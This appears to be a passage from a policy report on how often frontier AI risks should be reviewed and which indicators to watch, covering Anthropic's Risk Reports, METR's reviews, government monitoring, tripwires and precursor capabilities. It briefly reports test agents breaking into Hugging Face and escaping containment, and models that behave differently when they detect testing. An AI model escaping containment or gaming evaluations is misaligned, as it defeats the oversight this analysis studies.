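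A fixed schedule is a useful backstop because it prompts a review even when every other measure fails. The EU Code's six-monthly update works this way, and its wording is fairly strict. A change must be material to require an update between the scheduled ones, but to skip a scheduled update because nothing has happened, a company must be able to say that the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed at all. It can also skip one if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one it has already assessed.

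A backstop puts part of the system on a calendar. Supporters of event-based review can accept this because the dates set only the longest acceptable wait between reviews. But when capabilities improve slowly and nobody notices, reviews may usually come only after that full wait, so the length of the backstop deserves as much attention as the triggers.

### When the developer writes the triggers

Companies have an interest in choosing triggers that rarely go off. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework a score of zero for evaluation frequency. The company that wrote the framework says it typically repeats evaluations as a model "nears or completes training", but does not tie them to a fixed period or increase in compute. This wording lets staff decide when a model "nears" the end of training and make exceptions to what they "typically" do.

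The EU Code reduces this freedom by requiring a company to justify its trigger points and show the AI Office an unredacted framework. CSET points out that companies still decide how much risk is acceptable, but they must do so in advance, which makes it harder to relax the standard when a profitable release is near. The public can check little of this, because companies only have to publish summaries in limited circumstances.

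Outside checks are the better answer. An expert alert doesn't need the company's agreement, and data centre operators may be able to confirm how much compute a company used. But the means of checking are still limited. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from civil society groups warning that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

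An incident trigger depends on how well companies monitor their AI systems, and even honest companies can miss incidents. Virkkunen told journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. One reason was that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

### When the danger comes before release

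Developers use their most advanced models internally before anyone else can, often to write code or do research. A review tied to release comes too late for the risks of that work. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a review triggered by release would not have stopped them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) observe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have mostly tested models before deployment and through external interfaces, although the risks also depend on how developers use and govern models internally.

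The law in Europe is also uncertain. Four members of the European Parliament argue that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission disagrees. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that it would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Even if the Commission is right, the law would apply only after containment had failed.

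The natural reply is to move the triggers earlier. A government could require notice before training, and a company could run a full assessment before its staff first use a model or before it gives the model access to the internet. The Code already commits companies to lighter evaluations during development, and it allows them to choose internal use as a trigger point but does not require it. It requires a full assessment before the model goes on the market, when there are grounds to update the model's report, and for each six-monthly update, but not simply because staff start to use the model.

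Reviews triggered earlier still miss the months of internal use that follow, when staff may give a model new permissions almost daily. Charnock and colleagues therefore want independent evaluators to work inside companies with access similar to an employee's, to assess risks continuously and to report at least every quarter. The AI Office is considering something similar. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, it asks for experts to advise it on embedded evaluations.

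## The case for short cycles and continuous monitoring

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators inside AI companies to report every quarter. Others have proposed similar schemes, with reviews every few months or continuous monitoring, whether or not a company has released a model or reported an incident. They argue that important changes in AI are often too gradual to trigger a review and too fast for an annual panel to keep up with.

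Anthropic's own figures show how a large change can happen between annual reviews. The company estimates how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a brief instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If the rise was steady, it was about four percentage points a month, and no single month would have stood out. A panel that reviewed the figures in February and again a year later would have missed the rise while it was happening. The figures are rough, partly because Anthropic uses AI systems to help rate the work, but even a rough measure shows a trend if someone takes it often enough.

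The usual triggers can miss such a change. Bengio and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that leading scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25% since the start of the year. Recent gains of this kind had come largely without bigger training runs, so a trigger based on training compute might not have gone off. A trigger based on release can miss models that a company is already using internally. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November, and its staff were already using them to speed up their research.

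Leaving out internal models can also distort the trend. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails when the internal models are included, because the scores keep climbing faster than before.

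Another argument for short cycles is that nobody can forecast AI risk very far ahead. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to set a confident upper bound on the risk of losing control of AI, even over a period of months. If a finding of low risk holds for only a few months, reviewers have to replace it every few months.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, on a schedule separate from its model releases. In each report, the company assesses how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, sabotaging the company's own work or dangerously speeding up AI research.

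A report describes Anthropic as it stood on a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly available model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The company must also explain where its safeguards have departed from those it described in the last report, and whether its decisions since then to use new models internally still look reasonable. These explanations can reveal that staff have stopped applying a safeguard, which a trigger based on a model's capabilities would miss.

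With a lag L of one month and a cadence C of three to six months, the average detection delay is between two and a half and four months. The International AI Safety Report's is eight. Off-cycle updates can shorten Anthropic's delay further. It must publish an analysis of a single model in either of these cases:

- It publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
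- It determines that an internal model could pose risks of sabotage or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

The 30 days start only when the company makes its own determination, so slow or reluctant assessors could still delay an update. The second condition leaves out biological and chemical weapons, so an internal model that was unusually good at designing pathogens would not require an off-cycle update until its release, unless it also raised one of the other two risks.

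Anthropic has kept to its schedule so far. It published the first Risk Report in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on the 24th. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) dates the 186-page second report to 14 August, ten days short of six months later. That report's coverage date was 15 July, 30 days before publication, so the company used nearly all the time it had allowed itself. The third report is due in mid-February 2027. Between the first two, on 7 April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covered a single model, Claude Mythos Preview.

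Scheduled reviews can reveal models that a developer has not released. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an unreleased system more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest model until then. An annual review might not have mentioned Model 2 for months.

However, Anthropic has changed what it measures between reports, clarifying its threshold for automated AI research in April and revising it in July. The threshold is now met if Claude could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities are improving at double the earlier rate, probably because of automation, and seem likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by nine, a doubled year would multiply it by 81. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".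 Readers who compare the February and August judgements therefore have to check whether any change in the finding comes only from the new definition.

### Who checks the reports

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, welcomes the added transparency but notes that Anthropic's reports still rely largely on self-reporting. The policy addresses this through external review. Anthropic sends the reviewers a version of the report with only legally necessary redactions and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

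Full external review is compulsory only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached that threshold, and so whether outsiders must check its judgement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also request a review, but according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not requested one for the August report.

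METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, reviewed parts of both reports anyway. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the first report that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. The company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

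A short cycle has a clear advantage here. Reviewers could criticise the February report in May and see the next one in August. On an annual cycle, a conclusion based on 16 people's answers would have stood until 2027.

METR found more to question in the second report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might plausibly have passed the company's early-warning threshold already. Anthropic had published the report one month after its coverage date. METR's independent review came out on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after the coverage date, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more models.

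Another team at METR had completed a less demanding review somewhat faster. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October, working only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

### METR's fixed window for several companies

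METR has also designed its own periodic review. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. It covers the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including the models' unedited reasoning. Each also shared unpublished information on what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which confidential facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

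METR assesses companies rather than models because much of the risk comes from how a company uses its models. The same model may be fairly safe if it can only suggest code and much less safe if it runs experiments overnight with nobody watching. Assessing the companies over the same period makes it possible to describe the industry at one moment, without any company having to release anything first, and gives later rounds something to compare with.

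The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR is frank about the limits of the terms it offered:

- A company could leave without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise their information, and METR told readers only when it considered a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
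- METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

METR said it depends on good working relationships with the companies. Readers can therefore learn something about the industry from the report, but they cannot use it to hold a particular company to account.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 but does not seem to have published one by early December. Even on schedule, the second round would have come seven to nine months after the first, so METR's exercises are not yet more frequent than Risk Reports, though they do cover companies that publish nothing like a Risk Report.

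METR published a deeper study of one company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, data on training and access to staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times.

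### Monitoring by governments

Governments could do more of this measuring themselves. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that lawmakers could not keep pace with AI because they learned about it too late and mostly from the companies that build it. A government with its own staff and tools for measuring AI could notice an important new capability or a harmful product early, and would have its own figures when writing rules.

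Whittlestone and Clark proposed that officials continuously examine AI systems already in use for signs of harm, follow research through publications, open-source code and results on standard tests, and assess how mature AI is in areas that matter to policy, such as detecting objects in images. They suggested starting with small pilot projects. Officials would also learn from these which measurements were worth keeping.

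The strongest part of the proposal is its argument about cost. A commission has to recruit experts and collect evidence again for each report. A permanent team pays once to build a test or a database and can reuse it at much lower cost, so monthly reviews need not cost twelve times as much as annual ones. The proposal's reliance on public evidence is less sound now than it was in 2021, when researchers at leading companies published much of their best work. Counting papers would not have revealed the three models that Anthropic trained in the second half of 2026, so a government now also needs access to companies.

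Britain has built something close to this. Its AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models, sometimes before their release, and publishes findings on individual models as it finishes testing them. For example, the institute and its American counterpart published results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 that December.

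These posts provide news quickly, but readers may find it hard to see a trend because each post describes one model, tested under its own conditions. In December 2025 the institute brought together results from two years of testing on more than 30 systems in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers areas including cyberattack, biology and chemistry. The institute publishes individual results as tests are completed, but these largely follow the companies' release schedules, so its public output is less continuous than its testing.

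### Living reviews in medicine

Medical researchers have worked out rules for continuous review in more detail than anyone in AI. A standard systematic review collects all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works, and then gradually goes out of date. In *Living Systematic Reviews* (2014), Elliott and colleagues proposed an alternative, the continuously updated "living" review.

Since a living review takes more work, Elliott and colleagues recommended it in a 2017 paper only for questions that meet three conditions. The question must be a priority for people making decisions, the existing evidence must leave serious uncertainty, and new studies that could change the answer must be likely to appear.

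Cochrane, an international network that produces medical reviews, has guidance on keeping reviews up to date. Review teams state in advance how often they will search for new evidence and what will lead them to revise. They normally search every month. If they find nothing, they record the date of the search so that readers know the conclusion is still current. If they find a minor study, they can note it and wait. If they find evidence important enough to affect the conclusion, or how confident readers should be in it, they add it as soon as they can.

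Teams that run living reviews also need to know when to stop. *Proposed triggers for retiring a living systematic review* (Murad and colleagues, 2023) gives four grounds: the evidence has become conclusive, the question no longer matters much to decision-makers, no more studies are expected, or the money has run out. A team that stops can leave the last version in place with its date.

The question of whether AI systems can help someone make a biological weapon meets all three conditions for a living review. The Key Updates had to decide case by case which developments were "critical". A living review would solve this problem by setting the standard beforehand. A dated note that nothing important had changed would be useful to governments too.

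The analogy is limited, though, because successive trials of a drug test the same drug, so a tenth trial adds to what doctors know from the first nine. A test of a new AI model may reveal little about the previous model, and findings about the previous model may no longer matter. Reviewers of AI can use medicine's rules for searching, revising and stopping, but they cannot pool results across models as medical statisticians pool trials. As in medicine, each extra look at noisy evidence would also add another chance of a false alarm.

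### Cost and fatigue

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, required evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished one round three days late because its staff were improving their methods for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. According to the policy's change log, the three-month rule had also led teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods.

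This is serious evidence against quarterly reviews, since it comes from people who had to carry them out. A hurried test that fails to draw out a model's full abilities can make a dangerous model look safe, and four such tests a year are no better than two good ones. Anthropic introduced the 30-day coverage date in July 2026 for a similar reason, so that the authors would not have to incorporate last-minute changes.

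In-depth outside assessments are also slow. METR's study of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express, and produced a full report of about 100 pages. At that rate, one team studying Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in turn would need 44 weeks. More money may not speed this up soon. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the funds it has raised.

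Readers also tire. After the August report, the blogger thezvi remarked on having another 186 pages to read every so often, though almost all of the material was new. Thezvi had started as a sceptic but had come to think the reports worthwhile. Officials with less interest in the subject may read only the summary.

The best reply is to have computers do much of the measuring continuously, while people write a full assessment only every few months. Anthropic already monitors its internal AI agents this way. Business Today reports that in August 2026 the company analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in the month. A second system reviewed the agents' records afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. A team can read that many cases, but it depends on the software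 to choose the right ones.

The EU Code's lighter evaluations apply the same division to tests of dangerous capabilities, and a company could run them on every new version of a model. This would address Anthropic's complaint about the three-month rule, which required the full exercise each time. It would help less with dangers that take human volunteers or laboratory work to measure, because those tests would still be slow.

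### Dependence on access

Frequent review of companies' internal systems requires their continued cooperation. If they cooperate only partially, more reports may just mean more conclusions that outsiders cannot check. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its November study. METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether they mattered to its findings, but it could not restore the evidence.

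The public and private versions of a report can also leave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of what Anthropic wrote in August about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the company was to a figure that mattered for its own policy.

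ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the November redactions. McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would increase the danger by showing other companies how to go faster. This argument has some force for technical methods but is weaker for an overall estimate of the speed-up, since competitors would learn very little from it about how to achieve one. McCandlish also promised a company report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of Anthropic's progress and where it stood against its own policy.

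Supporters of short cycles reply that reviewers' access tends to grow with repetition. In its May review METR criticised a small staff survey, and by November it was examining internal scores and interviewing researchers. A regular schedule also makes a refusal easier to notice, because readers expect the next report and can ask why it is late. METR's pilot gave up part of that advantage by letting companies withdraw silently. If, before the next window opened, METR named the companies it had invited, the public would know if one refused.

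## How indicators are chosen, and the rival views of what to watch

Researchers disagree about what reviewers should measure. Some would track the computing power that goes into AI models. Others would test directly for a dangerous capability, or look for lesser skills that come before it. Still others would count incidents, or rehearse a government's emergency plan to see where it fails.

### What a good indicator needs

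A good indicator has a *causal link* to the harm, so a change in the indicator means the danger has changed too, for a reason someone can explain. This rules out figures that rise just because the industry is growing, such as the number of research papers. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, similarly requires a plausible account of how any "tripwire" would lead to harm. A tripwire is a capability that should trigger strong and possibly costly precautions.

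The indicator's *lead time* must also exceed the time reviewers take to notice the signal plus the time a response takes. In the cyberattack example, AI systems learned to spot known flaws ten months before they could carry out full break-ins. The panel takes between one and seven months to report a change, which leaves the government between three and nine months to respond. If a new defence takes six months to build, it will be ready in only about half of cases. This criterion rules out using a count of successful attacks to warn of the first one.

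*Sensitivity near the threshold* means that the indicator changes most around the capability level at which the decision is made. Multiple-choice questions about biology tend to lack this sensitivity. As Karnofsky observes, a model that does badly on easy questions is clearly far from dangerous, but a good score leaves it unclear whether the model is dangerous. An indicator also needs *room before saturation*, which rules out any test on which the best models already score near the maximum, unless its designers have a harder version ready.

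The time and money a measurement takes limit how often reviewers can repeat it. A laboratory study that lasts for months can't support a monthly review, however informative it is.

*Comparability over time* requires the same measurement under the same conditions, so loosely defined expert ratings do badly. In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) rated several systems for "Property X", a cluster of traits such as agency, long-range planning and strategic awareness that they consider intrinsically dangerous. They rated ChatGPT as low to medium and Gato, a general-purpose system from DeepMind, as high. They expected other experts to agree, but acknowledged that Property X had no settled definition and that nobody could yet measure it directly. A panel three years later might rate the same two systems differently.

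*Resistance to gaming* matters because developers have a stake in the result. A company can train a model on questions like those in a published test, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A fixed, public set of questions is therefore a poor basis for a decision that could delay a product.

No indicator does well on all seven criteria, because improving on one often makes another worse. The closer a measurement is to the harm, the less warning it tends to give. Harder questions delay saturation, but the new scores can't be compared with last year's. People who disagree about what to watch largely disagree about which of these weaknesses to accept. Help with making a biological weapon is a good case for comparing their views, since the harm could be enormous and nobody can safely test for it directly.

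### Watching the inputs

Training compute does well on several of the criteria. It is a physical quantity, so reviewers can compare a figure from 2026 with one from 2023. It has no top score, a model's behavior can't distort it, and early estimates give regulators a long time to prepare.

Compute is a poor guide to danger, but those who favor it as an indicator can accept this if it is used only to choose which models to examine more closely. Matteucci and colleagues propose a similar two-stage check that is not tied to compute. Regulators would first use general indicators to find highly capable systems under development, then evaluate those systems for Property X. Because so few skilled testers are available, even a rough filter is worth having if it takes almost no effort to apply.

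To track the risk that AI helps someone build a biological weapon, reviewers could watch the training compute of the largest models that learned from substantial amounts of biological data. But two models trained with the same compute can pose very different risks, for example because one company removed hazardous material from the training data and another did not. A small, specialised tool for designing biological molecules might also pose a greater risk than a much larger chatbot.

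### Testing for the dangerous capability itself

Officials need to know whether people can do something dangerous with a model that they couldn't do without it. A direct test comes closest to answering this. With every other indicator, officials have to infer the answer.

Karnofsky wants such tests to support "if-then commitments". A developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't. Karnofsky suggests six capabilities as tripwires:

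- advising a non-expert on how to produce and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- enabling states with moderate resources to develop such weapons as well as a top team of experts could
- making professional persuasion far more effective for the money spent
- bringing a moderately resourced state's cyber operations up to the level of the best intelligence services
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
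- automating AI research, or dramatically accelerating it

To make the list, a capability had to threaten great damage even after society adapted to it. Karnofsky looked for a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a smaller but real likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because early cases would lead banks to improve their detection before losses grew that large. Protections against the capability also had to be difficult to put in place, since a company can adopt easy ones as soon as a risk looks plausible. The capability had to be one that might emerge fairly soon, and its description had to be specific enough to guide the design of a test.

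The damage estimates were rough, and Karnofsky thought the case for the two cyber tripwires was probably weaker than the case for some of the others. Karnofsky also disclosed being married to Anthropic's president and having a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through that marriage.

Karnofsky pairs the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For the biological tripwire, volunteers with no relevant expertise would attempt harmless laboratory tasks as difficult as the hardest parts of the real work. Some would use the AI model, and a control group would use only resources such as search engines and textbooks. The indicator is the difference in success rates between the two groups. Evaluators could also give some volunteers a human expert to advise them, to estimate how much difference an AI as good as that expert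 would make. For tests of more advanced weapons work, Karnofsky cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

Even if volunteers do well with the model, it might add little to the danger outside the laboratory. But evaluators would have no harder practical test to find out, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has crossed the tripwire.

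Evaluators can't run limit evals often, but they can design cheaper tests of skills a model would need to pass one. A model that fails the cheaper test probably lacks the dangerous capability, so only models that pass it need the limit eval.

Direct tests are noisy as well as slow. Suppose 20 volunteers work with the model and 20 without it, and six succeed in the first group and two in the second. The success rate is three times as high with the model, but if the model made no difference, chance would still put at least six of the eight successes in the assisted group about 12% of the time. Larger groups would give a clearer answer, but they take longer to recruit and test, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the test ends.

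### Watching for precursors

By the time volunteers succeed at the hardest laboratory tasks with a model's help, a dangerous model already exists. Reviewers could get more warning by watching for a precursor, a lesser skill that appears earlier, but it is hard to know which of the many lesser skills to watch.

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a method for choosing. They call the chosen milestones canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. The organisers start with an event that worries them, and then take three steps:

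1. *Collect milestones.* The organisers ask experts from many fields what holds current systems back, and turn each limitation into a milestone. They ask only about what the experts know well. A machine-learning researcher, for example, describes the limits of everyday methods, and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack. Interviews can produce the list, and a survey of a larger group can check it.
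2. *Draw a causal map.* The experts connect the milestones with arrows. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B, and the experts can specify that B is impossible without A. They may draw separate maps and merge them or work as a group, and they can vote if they fail to agree.
3. *Choose the canaries.* The experts look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, because these unlock many others. They also look for bottlenecks, which every route to some important later milestone must pass through.

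One of their examples is the use of AI to manipulate voters. The organisers would interview people who run online political campaigns, who might report that targets stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot. Experts on machine learning and language development would then map the skills a more convincing bot would need. One of these, such as recognising the feelings expressed in a text, might be a canary.

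The other illustration concerns AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economic work. Cremer and Whittlestone took the milestones from interviews with 25 experts but drew the map themselves, so they regard it as far from definitive. They identified three candidate canaries from it. The first was the ability to represent the separate features of an input abstractly, which they thought underpinned grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. The second was flexible memory itself, and the third was the ability to reason about things not visible in a scene, such as another person's intentions.

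Counting arrows can mislead because the count depends on how finely the experts divide skills. If they split mathematical reasoning into algebra and geometry, a milestone that leads to it gains an arrow, although nothing about AI has changed. Cremer and Whittlestone expect researchers to revise the maps as they discover new sub-milestones and connections, and accept that a revision can create new canaries. Identifying a bottleneck doesn't depend on the count, but the experts can get it wrong if they overlook another route. If a dangerous capability is impossible without a certain skill, evaluators can rule out the capability in any system that lacks the skill. The skill's arrival is only a warning, because the system may still be missing something else.

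Cremer and Whittlestone would set a low bar for canaries, because they would rather monitor a few that turn out not to matter than miss an important one. They acknowledge that the method can't begin until someone has thought of the dangerous event, and that it assumes a delay between the canary and what follows. If later milestones come very quickly, a canary may give almost no lead time.

*Precursory Capabilities* (2025), a summary of two papers by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applies a similar idea to companies' safety policies. A precursory capability is a "but for" skill, one that an AI model must have to take a certain action. Apollo arranges these skills along a gradient from basic abilities to a "red line" of unacceptable risk. Developers would report each skill to a government AI institute as soon as they identified it and before they released the model, and the institutes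 would alert one another. Companies could also set a precaution for each step instead of waiting for the red line. Apollo wants the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to lead work on a first agreement about the steps, which standards organisations could then formalise.

A shared list would make it easier to compare companies, but a gradient works best if capabilities arrive roughly in order. Language models often master tasks that look hard while failing at some that look easy. If a model reached a dangerous capability without a skill listed as necessary, reviewers waiting for that skill would have no warning.

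To assess the risk of AI helping someone make a biological weapon, reviewers could track how well models work out why a harmless laboratory experiment failed, since a novice might well get stuck without such help. But students and drug companies want the same skill, so developers will improve it for good reasons. Reviewers could not tell from a high score whether the danger was two months or ten years away.

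### Watching incidents and real use

Incidents and usage records show what people try to do with AI outside evaluations. They can reveal uses that nobody thought to test, by people with more patience or better tools than test volunteers. They can also show whether a safeguard that worked in a test still works against someone determined to get around it.

Governments are starting to collect more of this evidence. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists incident-reporting duties that took effect in California in January 2026 and in the EU that August, and that will take effect in New York in January 2027. The paper points out that all three assume the government can trace an incident's cause and contain the incident; if it can't, the reports do little good.

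For biological weapons, the indicator could be the number of suspected attempts that AI companies stop. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said it had stopped multiple potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to such weapons.

Like an incident trigger, the count depends on how well companies monitor their systems. If better monitoring finds 12 cases instead of four, the danger may be no greater. Developers usually can't see what people do with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The first successful attempt could be the catastrophe that the indicator was supposed to prevent, so only failed or interrupted attempts can serve as a warning.

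### Starting from the response plan

Mengesha and colleagues doubt that governments can predict AI dangers well enough to prepare only for the most likely ones. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. Governments that use thresholds don't need to predict dates, but they can still disagree about where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it, and do nothing in the meantime.

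Mengesha and colleagues recommend capability-based planning, a method from defence and homeland security. Here "capability" means something a government can do, not something an AI system can do. Planners imagine many different crises and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each.

The pilot used four classes of crisis: AI-assisted biological attack, AI-assisted cyberattack, loss of control, and concentration of power. Within each class, the team varied three either-or features, such as whether someone intends the harm, which gives eight combinations. They chose scenarios for variety instead of likelihood and declared the features in advance so that readers could see any bias. Such bias skewed the list of capabilities that planners drew from an older American set, in which 12 of the 15 planning scenarios concerned terrorism.

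The team then paired actions with targets, such as "contain" with "deployment", to produce a list of 65 government capabilities. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers yes or no on whether it would meet a need, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects, each from 1 to 3.

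A government can interpret the results according to its own priorities. Under a "no-regret" rule, for example, it counts the scenarios in which a capability meets a need and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects. A more cautious government could count only capabilities that nothing else could replace in the worst scenarios.

The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and regards the results as illustrative. All but one of the 13 generally needed preparation before a crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules, so a government might sensibly start with these before it agrees on which danger is most likely. A full exercise would rate 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios, or 1,820 pairs,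 ideally with several raters for each pair.

This only partly answers the question of what to watch. Mengesha and colleagues admit that their method sets no triggers. It shows what a government should have ready but not when to invest in it. They ask planners to revisit the scenarios when monitored conditions cross signposts agreed beforehand, but leave others to choose the signposts. One way to fill the gap is to watch for evidence that each capability the plan depends on would fail. Officials can do this now, whatever they believe about AI progress. From a failure, they can learn what to fix and how much warning they need from their other indicators, since a response that takes six months will come too late if they have only four months' warning.

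For a biological attack, the indicator could be how long health officials take, in a surprise exercise, to recognise a deliberate outbreak and begin the planned response. If they took longer than the plan allowed, the government would have to act even if no AI model had changed. But this indicator can't show whether AI is making an attack more likely, and an exercise tests only the crises its designers imagined. A country that did well in an influenza exercise in 2019 could still have been unprepared for COVID-19.

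### The OECD's AI capability indicators

All of these approaches start from a harm, but the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, starts from human abilities. In June 2025 it released a trial version of nine indicators. Six cover mental and social abilities: language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, learning and memory, and critical thinking. The other three cover vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence.

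Each indicator has five levels, which OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains in detail. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information in a web search. Level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. Each step up brings a different kind of difficulty, not just a higher score. The rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. It describes the state of the art as a whole, so a particular system may lack some of the abilities at that level. Raters use formal tests and competitions where these exist and expert judgement where they don't, especially at the higher levels.

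The first ratings described AI as of November 2024 and ranged from level 2 to level 3. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* reports that models such as GPT-4o reached level 3 for language because they had an advanced grasp of meaning and could handle several kinds of input. They did not reach a higher level because they tended to make things up and had limited ability to learn as they went along.

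To update the ratings, OECD staff plan to follow results on the tests already linked to the scales, search the literature for new tests and summarise the changes. A network of AI researchers and psychologists would then check the summary. The OECD also planned a monthly expert survey on abilities that public tests don't cover. It scheduled the first update for the start of 2026. That year the project team made keeping the indicators current a priority and asked for evidence in Futurium's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, but it does not seem to have published new ratings by early December.

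Human abilities change slowly, so the scales should remain comparable for as long as AI falls short of those abilities. The scales suit questions about work and education, and the OECD has since used them to estimate which occupations are most exposed to AI. They are less suitable for tracking danger, because a model could become much more helpful to an attacker without moving up a level. The scales also require reliability, so a system that usually fails can be rated low and still be dangerous. An employer has little use for a system that succeeds one time in ten, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts with it, and can tell when one has worked, has about a 65% chance of at least one success.

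### Should indicators be public?

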